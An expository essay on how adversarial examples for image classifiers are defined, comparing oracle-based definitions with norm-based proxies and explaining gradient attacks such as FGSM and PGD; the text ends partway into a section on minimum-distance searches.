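# Distance Metrics and Human Judgement as Stand-ins for the Oracle in Definitions of Adversarial Examples

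## What is an adversarial example, and why does its definition need an oracle?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known case. GoogLeNet, a large neural network that classifies images, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. After the researchers added a small, calculated change, the network labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence. No value in the image moved by more than 0.007, which on that network's scale is the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The gibbon label counts as wrong only because people who look at the altered picture still see a panda. No part of the computation checked this, and the panda label was carried over from the original photograph.

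The idea dates from 2013, when two groups published it independently. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), attacked detectors of malicious PDF files and tried the same method on handwritten digits. *AdversariaLib* (2016), which describes a software library for such attacks, shows how a program alters an image of a 3 step by step until a linear classifier, trained to tell 3s from 7s, labels it a 7. Late in 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too slight to see had a similar effect on neural networks that recognise photographs. In one example, reproduced in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), the network AlexNet labels a dog an ostrich. Ian Goodfellow says in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that he coined the term "adversarial example" while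 helping to write the Szegedy paper. He treats the two discoveries as concurrent. Biggio's group published first, but Goodfellow's earliest written record of Szegedy's result is an e-mail from 2012.

A classifier is a function that takes an input, here usually an image stored as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. Researchers train it by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce a loss, a score that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. A perturbation is a change added to an original input. The radius, written ε (epsilon), is the largest perturbation size an experiment allows. An attack is a procedure that searches within the radius for a perturbation that changes the classifier's label. A defence is any way of building or running a classifier that makes attacks fail more often. The most important defence here is adversarial training, in which the attack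 runs during training and the classifier learns from the attacked inputs, each with the label of its original.

Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST holds greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet holds larger photographs in a thousand classes. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, typical MNIST radii let each pixel change by up to 0.3 or 0.4. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined both limits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Radii for ImageNet photographs are far smaller, as in the panda case. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a network mislabel ImageNet pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. For CIFAR-10, Goodfellow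 and his co-authors used 0.1, but they had rescaled the images first, so that figure is not directly comparable with the others.

They justified these choices differently, relying on human readers for MNIST and on the precision of equipment for digital images in general. An MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, they argued, so a classifier should tolerate a shift of 0.25, and people can read the shifted digits easily. For digital images in general, they argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond to a change too small for the sensor or the file to store.

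### Three ways to measure a change

Let v be the list of changes to the n values in an image. For p of 1 or more, the p-norm of v is (|v₁|^p + … + |vₙ|^p)^(1/p). Carlini and Wagner name three widely used measures. L0, which the formula covers only by convention, is the number of changed pixels. L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the size of the largest single change.

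Two changes to an MNIST image show how far apart the measures can lie.

| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels, each by 1 | 20 | 4.47 | 1 |
| all 784 pixels, each by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

Changing 20 pixels by 1 each gives an L2 distance of √(20 × 1²) ≈ 4.5, and changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 each gives √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8. The second change is about 39 times as large as the first by L0, but a tenth as large by L-infinity. An experiment with an L-infinity radius of 0.3 would therefore allow the second change and forbid the first. That is a sensible outcome for a digit. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 after changes to only 20 pixels, whereas a shift of 0.1 across the image leaves the digit legible.

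Goodfellow used a similar comparison to argue for L-infinity and against L2. He looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. By L2, the closest pair was a 4 and a 9, 2.83 apart, almost exactly the length of the uniform 0.1 change in the table. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, added to a 4 that remained a 4, had an L2 length of 4.8. So an L2 limit large enough to allow the harmless noise also allows a 4 to be swapped for a 9. L-infinity orders the two changes correctly, with the noise at 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits at 0.76, because an attacker under that limit cannot concentrate the whole change on a few pixels to erase a stroke. This evidence is incomplete, though, because the smallest change that would turn one digit into another may be well below the distance between two digits that people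 actually wrote.

### Definitions with an oracle

The broadest definition of an adversarial example, which does not involve distance, is any input x* that an attacker has created such that f(x*) ≠ O(x*). Here f(x) is the classifier's label for an input x, and O is the oracle, a function that gives the task's true label for every input. For images, the true label is usually what people would say the image shows.

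Goodfellow cautions that human labellers may be the best approximation to the truth, but they make mistakes and fall for optical illusions, so he would measure a classifier against correct behaviour rather than human perception. He also counts some unperturbed inputs as adversarial examples. One is a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, a setting he chose to cause an error. A strong vision model returned only the tag "material". His family could tell it was fruit, and apple was their top guess, but they weren't sure, so the true label comes from the man who put the apple in the bag.

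Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, objected that earlier definitions had overlooked the oracle. They define it as the decision process that generates the true labels for a particular task, and they assume that it contains no noise, which sets aside any disagreement among annotators. Given an original x, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

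1. f(x) ≠ f(x′), so the classifier's label changes.
2. d(g(x), g(x′)) < δ, so the two inputs lie close together by the oracle's own measure.
3. O(x) = O(x′), so the true label stays the same.

In the second condition, g extracts the features that the oracle uses, d is a distance between those features, and δ is a small limit. People who label handwritten digits ignore background pixels, so a change confined to the background might be large in pixel distance but close to zero in d. The definition also assumes that the classifier labels x correctly. Without this assumption, a change that corrected a mistake by the classifier would meet all three conditions.

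Tramèr and colleagues address a case that this definition leaves out: inputs that show nothing, such as a 28 by 28 grid of random values. Their oracle returns either a class label or the symbol ⊥, a garbage class for images that people could not label. The classifier has no such option and returns a digit even for random noise. If such inputs counted, every classifier of this type would fail on an enormous set of meaningless images, so Tramèr and colleagues require the classifier to agree with the oracle only where the oracle returns a class label.

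For object detectors, which pick out objects within a scene, *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan, 2020) splits the oracle's extra answer into one for natural images outside the listed classes and another for noise. The paper's attack generates logos that a detector labels as traffic signs. The label is an error because a person who saw such a logo on a van would call it neither a traffic sign nor noise.

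### Replacing the oracle with a distance

For images, nobcan write O down as a program. A program that returned the true label of every input would be a perfect classifier, and we would have no reason to train f. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to their own definition. The alternative is to ask people, but Goodfellow points out that this is slow and expensive if someone has to label every attack image. People also can't label every possible image in advance, because with 256 grey levels per pixel there are about 10^1888 different images of MNIST size. The training set supplies labels for 60,000.

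Researchers therefore take an input x whose label the dataset supplies, allow any change up to ε under some norm, and treat every input in that region as having the same label as x. This gives the usual definition, in which x* is an adversarial example for a correctly classified x if f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε. Tramèr and colleagues call this a sensitivity adversarial example. A computer can check both conditions without consulting the oracle again, because the dataset already contains the label of x. Adversarial training relies on the same assumption. Goodfellow and colleagues compare it to a procedure in which the model requests labels for new points, except that "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" replaces the human.

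The usual definition assumes that O(x*) = O(x) for every x* within the radius. Tramèr and colleagues state this assumption outright. Wang and colleagues had already found it, unstated, in most of the earlier work. They show that two steps lead to the usual definition. The first is to assume that inputs close together in the oracle's feature space have the same true label with probability 1, which they call continuity "almost everywhere". Condition 3 then follows from condition 2, so a definition can omit it. This step seems fairly mild. The second, which most researchers also took, is to replace the oracle's distance with a norm on the raw input. Nothing guarantees that the two agree, and Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance which always agreed with the oracle would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier.

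If a perturbation within the radius really does turn a 3 into a 5, the assumption fails and the scoring is reversed. A model that changes its answer to 5 counts as a failure, and one that still answers 3 counts as robust. Researchers normally fix one radius for a whole test set, so it has to be small enough to preserve the true digit even in the image that is easiest to change.

### Unnoticeable, label-preserving, unsuspicious

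People who use the same formula disagree about what the radius is for. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, start from inputs that are visually indistinguishable from natural ones, but use an L-infinity limit because they find "visually indistinguishable" hard to define rigorously. Goodfellow calls the wish for imperceptible perturbations a common misconception. He wants the radius, ε, to be as large as possible without changing the input's true class, because a larger radius tests the classifier on more of the input space. The first aim therefore calls for a smaller radius than the second. Biggio and colleagues had argued in 2013 that the distance should reflect the attacker's effort or cost. Their example, however, is a spammer who can change only a certain number of words before the message loses its meaning, so the limit there also depends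 on preserving content.

Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) separated these requirements in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* by asking what real attackers need. They inferred a common set of rules from well over fifty papers, most of which proposed defences. Under these rules, the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may perturb it up to a norm limit. They then looked for a product or service where an attack would work only if a person could see no difference between the perturbed input and the original, but found no convincing example.

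Preserving the content was much easier to motivate. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter while keeping the fight possible to follow. Viewers will put up with cropping or a film of a television screen. Avoiding suspicion is a different constraint. A face-recognition system might bar a group of people from a building where the guards at the door do not know their faces. Any disguise will do if it looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. The guards have no original to compare it with, so there is no starting point for a distance limit.

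An unnoticeable change to an ordinary image meets the other two requirements almost automatically, since a person who sees no difference has no reason to change the label or suspect tampering. A noticeable change can meet one of those two without the other. A digit under heavy grey noise keeps its label but looks tampered with, while a 3 neatly redrawn as a 5 does not look suspicious but has lost its label. The panda's change, at 0.007, meets all three requirements, so it makes little difference which one a researcher has in mind. At the MNIST radii of 0.3 and 0.4, the change is easy to see, and the label borrowed from the original is correct only if the content has survived.

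## Can a distance measure replace the oracle exactly?

When a perturbation changes an image's content and therefore its true label, researchers disagree on whether a classifier should match the original label or the new one. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the existing definitions by what each one compares with f(x′), the classifier's answer on the altered input.

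| Definition | x′ counts as an error if | True label needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | none |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ O(x) | the original's |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ O(x′) | the altered input's |

All three definitions require x′ to lie within the radius of an original x. The classifier's adversarial risk is the probability that a randomly drawn x has at least one x′ that meets the definition. The usual definition from the previous section is prediction change, limited to originals that the classifier labels correctly. For those originals, f(x) equals O(x), so prediction change and corrupted instance give the same result.

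Diochnos and colleagues give two assumptions that together make all three definitions agree. Initial correctness means that the classifier labels every original correctly, and truth proximity means that no perturbation within the radius changes the true label. Truth proximity alone is enough to make the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree.

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the error-region risk "exact in the ball". The ball around x is the set of all inputs within the radius, and the classifier has to match the oracle at every point in it. The paper calls the corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball". That name suggests prediction change, but the formula compares f(x′) with O(x).

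### A threshold on a line

Suppose inputs are single numbers, and the true label is positive above 0 and negative otherwise. The test point is 0.3 and the radius is 0.35, so an attacker can reach any input from −0.05 to 0.65.

| Model | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect (positive above 0) | vulnerable | vulnerable | robust |
| always positive | robust | robust | vulnerable |
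| positive above 0.2 | vulnerable | vulnerable | vulnerable |

The perfect model correctly predicts "negative" at −0.05, but it counts as vulnerable under prediction change and corrupted instance because this differs from both its own prediction at 0.3 and the true label at 0.3. The always-positive model passes both tests because its prediction never changes. Only the error-region definition counts its error at −0.05. The model with its threshold at 0.2 makes an ordinary adversarial error at 0.1, where it switches to "negative" although the true label is still positive. All three definitions count this error.

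With a radius of 0.25, the definitions no longer disagree. The attacker can reach only 0.05 to 0.55, where every true label is positive. Under every definition, the perfect and always-positive models pass at this test point and the model with the shifted threshold fails.

Gourdeau and colleagues give a more extreme case. Their inputs are strings of bits, and the true label depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits reverses the true label. Under the corrupted-instance definition with a radius of one bit, the true labelling rule therefore has a risk of 1, the worst possible, while its error-region risk is 0.

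The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction, so that prediction change makes a poor classifier look robust. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules of the form "answer 1 if all of these bits are 1, otherwise 0" on uniformly random bit strings. Suppose the true rule checks 4 bits and the classifier has learned a rule that checks 100. An attacker needs about 50 bit flips on average to change the classifier's answer, according to their formula for prediction change. Yet the average distance to an input that the classifier gets wrong is at most 5 flips, according to their bound for error region. The attacker only has to switch on whichever of the 4 bits are off. This makes the true label 1, but the classifier almost certainly still answers 0 because its rule requires all 100 bits to be 1. This mistake is realistic, since the textbook learning algorithm Find-S produces overlong rules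 like this for many targets.

The error-region definition gives the sensible result in each of these cases, and both groups of researchers prefer it. However, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis that continues Gourdeau's work, describes it as much less studied than the constant-in-the-ball definition. The obvious reason is that someone has to supply O(x′) for inputs outside the dataset.

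More data of the same kind may not help. Gourdeau and colleagues show this with two candidate rules for the true label, one that uses the first bit of the input and one that uses the second. The two bits are equal in every input drawn from the data, so no number of training examples can distinguish the rules, and a classifier that uses either has no ordinary error. If an attacker flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree. Any label the classifier gives the altered input is wrong under one of the rules, so its error-region risk is at least a half under at least one of them. Finding out which rule is correct would require the true label of an altered input, and that means consulting the oracle.

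### Adding the oracle to the distance limit

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) keeps the usual definition and adds the condition O(x′) = O(x), so x′ counts as adversarial only if it has the same true label as x. This is close to the definition by Wang and colleagues, but it uses a norm on the raw input instead of the oracle's own distance. If the classifier is already wrong on x, Suggala and colleagues treat that as an ordinary classification error and leave it out of the adversarial risk.

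The revised definition was a response to claims that no classifier can be both accurate and robust. The proposed explanation for this conflict is that two inputs with different true labels sometimes lie within ε of each other. Any classifier that is right about both must change its answer between them, and the older definitions count that change as a weakness. Under the revised definition, the conflict provably disappears. A classifier that minimises ordinary risk plus any multiple of adversarial risk is Bayes optimal, meaning that it picks the more probable label for each input. The proof assumes that the oracle is itself Bayes optimal and that training can select any function, so it shows that a good classifier exists but not that a real training run would find one.

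In the example on the line, neither the perfect model nor the always-positive one has any adversarial error under the revised definition. That is correct for the perfect model. The always-positive model fails at −0.05, but that point has a different true label from 0.3, and the definition excludes such points. A negative test point doesn't produce adversarial error either, because the model already misclassifies it and the mistake counts toward ordinary risk. Ordinary risk will therefore reveal the problem if negative inputs are common in the data. If they are rare or absent, an attacker can still create one from 0.3, and neither kind of risk will reveal the problem.

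### Invariance errors and the label-changing distance

Tramèr, Behrmann and their co-authors gave this missing failure a definition of its own. For a correctly classified x, Tramèr and colleagues call x* an invariance adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. f(x*) = f(x), so the classifier keeps its answer.
2. O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥, so the true label has changed to another class.
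3. ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

The ⊥ in condition 2 excludes digits smeared until nobody can read them. Condition 3 sets a limit that rules out a trivial attack. Without that limit, someone attacking an image of an 8 could present any other digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8.

Whether such an input can exist at a given radius depends on how far x is from the nearest input of another class. This is the label-changing distance:

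ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {O(x), ⊥} }

Here Δ is the perturbation, and ε*(x) is the size of the smallest Δ that gives x a different class label. On the line, ε*(0.3) = 0.3, because 0 is the nearest negative input. The value depends on the norm, the oracle and the input, but not on any classifier. If the radius is smaller than ε*(x), every input in the ball that people can label has the same label as x, so x has no invariance adversarial example. The usual definition is then correct at x, at least for inputs that have a label.

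### Why an aligned distance amounts to a classifier

A more ambitious aim is a distance that reflects the oracle's labels everywhere. Tramèr and colleagues say that a distance is aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same true label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label. In symbols, if O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x), then dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

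This requirement is strict, and ordinary distance fails it even on the number line. The number 5 has the same label as 0.3 but is 4.7 away, while −0.05 has a different label and is 0.35 away. Norms on photographs fail too. Tramèr and colleagues show that a change of L2 length 19 can replace the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the goldfinch in place.

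They also prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. The proof has two directions. Suppose first that someone has an aligned distance. The following procedure then classifies any input x:

1. Choose one labelled example of each class, a₁ to a_C, where a_k has true label k. For MNIST this takes ten images, plus one illegible image if x itself may be unlabelable.
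2. Measure dist(x, a_k) for every k.
3. Return the label of the nearest example.

Let y be the true label of x, which is not an input to the procedure. Among the examples, only a_y has the same label as x. Substituting a_y for x₁ and any other a_k for x₂ in the definition gives dist(x, a_y) < dist(x, a_k). So a_y is the nearest example, and the procedure returns y. This holds for every x, so the procedure is always correct.

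For the other direction, suppose that f is a perfect classifier, and let dist(x, x′) be 0 if f(x) = f(x′) and 1 otherwise. Inputs with the same true label are then at distance 0 and inputs with different true labels are at distance 1, so this distance is aligned.

Anyone who has one of the two can therefore build the other with almost no extra work, so neither can be much easier to obtain. (The published proof also takes limits along infinite sequences of inputs, but the argument works without them.) The distance built from f contains no information about how much an input has changed. A ball of radius 0.5 around an image of a 3 would contain every possible image of a 3 and nothing else, so testing a model within that ball would mean testing it on the whole class.

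### How much the proof rules out

The proof relates the difficulty of two tasks but sets no minimum difficulty for either. On the line, a program can compute the true label with a single comparison, so an aligned distance is just as easy to write. But for photographs, where no such program exists, the result rules out using an aligned distance to avoid solving the classification problem.

But a robustness test does not need an aligned distance. Alignment is a global property, defined by comparing every input of a class with every input outside it, however far away. A test with a limited radius only needs the radius at each test input x to be smaller than ε*(x). For example, ordinary distance on the line is misaligned, but a radius of 0.25 around 0.3 still preserves the true label.

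Suggala and colleagues prove that, under a similar condition, the older kind of definition still leads to a Bayes-optimal classifier. They drop the requirement O(x′) = O(x) from their adversarial risk and assume there is zero probability of drawing an x within ε of a point with a different true label. The result holds when minimising ordinary risk plus any multiple of this simplified risk. If the assumption fails, minimising the same sum may produce a different classifier.

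So an imperfect norm can be a sound proxy for the oracle if the radius is small enough, but it is hard to know how small that is. A single altered image that people assign to a new class proves that ε*(x) is no larger than the change that produced it. Proving that ε*(x) is larger than some radius requires someone to confirm that every image in the ball keeps its class, which brings back the problem that the distance limit was meant to solve. In practice, researchers judge whether the content survives in a sample of perturbed images, which can show that a radius is too large but not that it is safe.

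Using one radius for a whole test set creates a second problem. The points 0.3 and 2 on the line have label-changing distances of 0.3 and 2. A radius of 0.25 is safe for both but leaves most of the positive numbers around 2 untested. A radius of 1 tests much more of the region around 2 but requires the wrong answer at some points near 0.3.

### The trade-off between small and large radii

Tramèr and colleagues turn this into a general argument about misaligned distances. Setting aside unlabelable inputs, suppose the distance is misaligned at an input x with true label y. This means that some input x₁ with label y is no closer to x than some input with another label. Let x₂ be the nearest input with a different label, so its distance from x is ε*(x). Every input with another label is at least ε*(x) from x, so x₁ is too.

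Now suppose that a model meets the usual robustness requirement at x, which means that it answers y throughout the ball of radius ε.

- If ε < ε*(x), then x₁ lies outside the ball. The requirement puts no constraint on the model's answer there, so the model may get x₁ wrong even though the true label has not changed. This would be a sensitivity error beyond the radius.
- If ε ≥ ε*(x), then x₂ lies inside the ball. The model has to answer y there, but y is not the true label of x₂. So x₂ is an invariance adversarial example.

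The case ε = ε*(x) belongs with the large radii, although Tramèr and colleagues group it with the small ones. Their definition allows perturbations of size exactly ε, so the ball already contains x₂.

A small radius permits errors outside the ball but doesn't force them, so a perfect classifier still meets the requirement. The argument against a large radius is stronger, because every model that meets the requirement must then make an error, and a perfect classifier doesn't meet it. On the line, a model that answers "positive" only between 0 and 0.6 meets the requirement at 0.3 with a radius of 0.25 but is still wrong about 0.9. With a radius of 0.35, every model that meets the requirement is wrong from −0.05 to 0. The trade-off therefore limits what a norm-based requirement can guarantee, but it doesn't rule out a model free of both kinds of error. Tramèr and colleagues found the forced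 errors in MNIST classifiers trained to be robust.

Ordinary test data can miss a sensitivity error beyond the radius. The data would expose the error if 0.9 turned up as a test point, but Tramèr and colleagues assume that the data cover only some of the inputs people can label. A heavily altered digit can be perfectly legible and still never occur in an ordinary test set, in which case neither the accuracy figure nor the robustness test at a small radius includes it.

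### A condition on features

Wang and colleagues looked for an exact condition on the features a classifier uses. They divide both the classifier and the oracle into two stages. The first turns an input into a list of features, and the second applies a simple rule to choose a label. In a neural network, the features are the values just before the final classification layer.

Let D_O(x, x′) be the oracle's distance from their definition of an adversarial example, and D_f(x, x′) the corresponding distance in the classifier's features. Wang and colleagues call a classifier strong-robust if it almost always gives the same answer to two inputs that are close for the oracle and have the same true label:

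P( f(x) = f(x′) | O(x) = O(x′), D_O(x, x′) < δ_O ) > 1 − η

Here δ_O is the limit on closeness and η is a small probability of exceptions. Their main theorem gives a condition for this, which has to hold for every pair of inputs:

D_O(x, x′) < δ_O ⇒ D_f(x, x′) < δ_f

This means that any two inputs that are close in the oracle's features are also close in the classifier's. (The paper calls the classifier's topology "finer", but by the paper's own definition, the oracle's is finer.) The theorem assumes that the classifier, like the oracle, is continuous almost everywhere. For the classifier, this condition applies to inputs within δ_f of each other in its own features.

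The condition is sufficient because any two inputs that are close for the oracle are then also close for the classifier, and continuity gives them the same label. Wang and colleagues also claim that the condition is necessary, but their proof assumes that two inputs far apart in the classifier's features get different labels. This may not be true, since a classifier could extract a feature and then ignore it in its final rule. For example, their own strong-robust but useless model, which gives the same answer to everything, would remain strong-robust however many irrelevant features it extracted. The condition is necessary only if the extra differences affect the decision.

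With that correction, the theorem explains how one unnecessary feature can make an accurate classifier vulnerable to attack. Suppose the true label depends only on whether a feature a is positive, while the classifier checks whether a + b is positive. In the training data b is always close to a, so the classifier is accurate. If an input has a = 1 and b = 1, an attacker can change b to −2, which lowers the sum from 2 to −1 and flips the classifier's answer. The oracle does not use b, so D_O is 0, while the classifier's features have moved by 3. Since b can move any distance without affecting D_O, no choice of δ_O and δ_f satisfies the condition. Wang and colleagues give the example of malicious-PDF detectors that check for features such as a long comment section, which does not affect whether a file is malicious.

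The damage the feature does depends on its range and weight. If b can vary only between −1 and 1 and the classifier computes a + 0.1b, the attacker can flip the answer only where a is within 0.1 of zero. Wang and colleagues claim that a classifier of the continuous kind is either strong-robust or open to attack at almost every input. Their claim holds only if features have unlimited range, which they assume in their corollary about unnecessary features, but pixel values are bounded.

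By their analysis, a classifier that lacks a feature the oracle uses can be strong-robust if it has no unnecessary features, but it cannot be accurate. Strong-robustness concerns only pairs with the same true label, so a classifier can satisfy it even if its answer stays the same when the missing feature and the true label change together. If such a change fits within the radius, the result is an invariance adversarial example. A classifier that uses exactly the oracle's features can avoid both these invariance errors and the sensitivity errors that extra features lead to, though it still needs the right decision rule.

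A further corollary is that the choice of norm does not matter if the classifier and the oracle share the same feature space. It relies on the fact that, in a finite-dimensional space, every ball in one norm contains a smaller ball in any other norm. The balls must be free to shrink as far as necessary, but experiments use a ball of fixed size, and then the norm does matter. In Goodfellow's comparison of MNIST digits, for example, L-infinity separated harmless noise from a change of digit and L2 did not.

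## How do gradient methods find adversarial examples within a distance limit?

When a distance limit replaces the oracle, a computer can search for adversarial examples without asking anyone what an image shows. Researchers set up the search in two ways. Let x be an original image with dataset label y, let Δ be the perturbation, and let L(x + Δ, y) be the loss.

- Fixed radius: maximise L(x + Δ, y) subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε.
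- Minimum distance: minimise ‖Δ‖ subject to f(x + Δ) ≠ f(x).

Both versions also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1, so the result is still an image. In a targeted attack, f(x + Δ) has to equal one particular wrong class t.

Neither problem includes the oracle. The fixed-radius version uses y, the true label of x, as the label of x + Δ too, without any check that it still applies. The minimum-distance version uses only the classifier's outputs. Its solution is the minimal adversarial perturbation, and its formula matches the label-changing distance with f in place of O, apart from the allowance for unlabelable images. An attack that turns a 3 into a real 5 therefore solves its problem just as well as one that leaves the 3 legible.

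Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the fixed-radius problem to define the attacked inputs for adversarial training. They wanted the allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity. They used L-infinity and left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research. Either problem can use any distance that a program can compute, including metrics trained on human judgements.

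The search uses the loss because it changes smoothly as the pixel values change. The label stays constant and then jumps, so the search can't use it to choose a direction. The gradient of the loss is a list of n numbers, one for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Anyone who has the network's parameters can compute the gradient with backpropagation, which is also used in training.

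### One step along the gradient

Write g for the gradient at x. For a small perturbation,

L(x + Δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁Δ₁ + … + gₙΔₙ.

The attacker can't change L(x, y), so they make the sum as large as possible within the radius. The best perturbation depends on the norm.

- Under L-infinity, every pixel may move by up to ε regardless of the others. The attacker raises each pixel with a positive gᵢ by ε and lowers each pixel with a negative gᵢ by ε, so Δ = ε · sign(g). The loss rises by about ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).
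- Under L2, the sum is largest when Δ points in the same direction as g, so Δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂. The rise is about ε‖g‖₂.
- Under L1, the sum of the absolute changes, each unit of change spent on pixel i gains |gᵢ|. The attacker spends everything on the single most influential pixel, and the rise is about ε times the largest |gᵢ|.

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the L-infinity version, named it the fast gradient sign method, and used it to make the panda image. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the L2 version as Fast Gradient L2.

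Although the method is crude, Goodfellow's group used it at a radius of 0.25 on MNIST to make a simple softmax classifier mislabel 99.9% of the test images and a deeper network mislabel 89.4%. For logistic regression, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the step is exactly optimal. The attack raised the error rate of one such model, which told 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%.

Their explanation is that many tiny changes add up. If the weights have an average size of m, moving all n pixels by ε in the right direction shifts the score by εmn, or 784εm for an MNIST image. If each pixel moves by ε in a random direction instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only about √784 εm = 28εm if the weights are similar in size. So a classifier can still classify an image correctly after random noise is added, but misclassify it after a calculated change of the same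 L-infinity size.

It is less clear how far this linear account holds for deep networks. Many networks compute a function made of flat pieces joined at kinks, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the pieces along different directions. The attacked image lay on a different piece from the original, and the attack direction crossed more kinks than a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. I think that is too strong, because a function with many small kinks can still be close to a straight line. Carlini and Wagner measured the target class's score on the way from the original image to the adversarial example, using a thousand test images each from MNIST and CIFAR, and found that its correlation with a straight line was above 0.9.

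However, increasing the radius does little to make a single-step attack more effective. According to the 2018 survey, the fast gradient sign method's error rates on ImageNet stayed between 63 and 69% as the radius grew sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

### A classifier with weights 3 and 4

The two optimisation problems are easiest to compare on a linear classifier with two inputs. Its score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, and the predicted class is "positive" when the score is above zero. Suppose the score at x is 1. To bring it down to zero, the attacker needs 3Δ₁ + 4Δ₂ = −1. Many perturbations satisfy this equation, and the smallest one is different under each norm.

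| Perturbation (Δ₁, Δ₂) | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1/7, −1/7) | **0.143** | 0.202 | 0.286 |
| (−0.12, −0.16) | 0.16 | **0.2** | 0.28 |
| (0, −1/4) | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.25** |

The L-infinity solution shifts both inputs by 1/7, which lowers the score by 3/7 + 4/7 = 1. The L2 solution moves the inputs in the ratio 3 to 4, straight towards the boundary, and has length 1/5. The L1 solution leaves x₁ unchanged and lowers x₂, which has the larger weight, by 1/4.

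The denominators 7, 5 and 4 are the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms of the weight vector (3 + 4, √(3² + 4²) and the larger of 3 and 4). In general, the size of the smallest perturbation, measured in a p-norm, is the score divided by the q-norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. L-infinity therefore pairs with L1, and L2 pairs with itself.

These distances also solve the fixed-radius problem. Within an L-infinity radius of 0.1, the attacker can lower the score by at most 0.7, which is not enough to change the label. A radius of 0.15 lets the score fall by 1.05, and the attack succeeds. For a linear classifier, the solutions to the two problems give the same information. Neither problem has a simple exact solution for a deep network, so a search may miss an adversarial example that exists, and a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the size of the minimal adversarial perturbation.

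The calculation is the same whether the classifier is wrong beyond the boundary or the true label also changes there, as with the threshold on a line.

### Projected gradient descent

The obvious improvement on one large step is to take many small ones and recompute the gradient each time. Mądry and colleagues popularised this as projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an L-infinity radius it works as follows:

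1. Start from a random point in the ball by adding a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project back into the ball: if a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, set it to the nearest allowed value. Do the same for values below 0 or above 1.
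5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained CIFAR-10 models against ten such steps, with a radius of 8/255 and a step of 2/255. With these settings, a pixel whose original value is 100 on the 0 to 255 scale may range from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing up, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection resets to 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the pixel moves back down, which a one-step attack can't do. Under L2, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε whenever it is longer than that.

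PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, but not necessarily the highest one. To see how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The maxima were far apart, but their loss values were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher maxima. The conjecture was reasonable, although the experiment could not rule out rare, higher maxima that none of the runs reached.

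### Searching for the smallest change

The minimum-distance problem is the older of the two for neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label t. They replaced the hard condition f(x + Δ) = t with a penalty and minimised

c‖Δ‖ + L(x + Δ, t).

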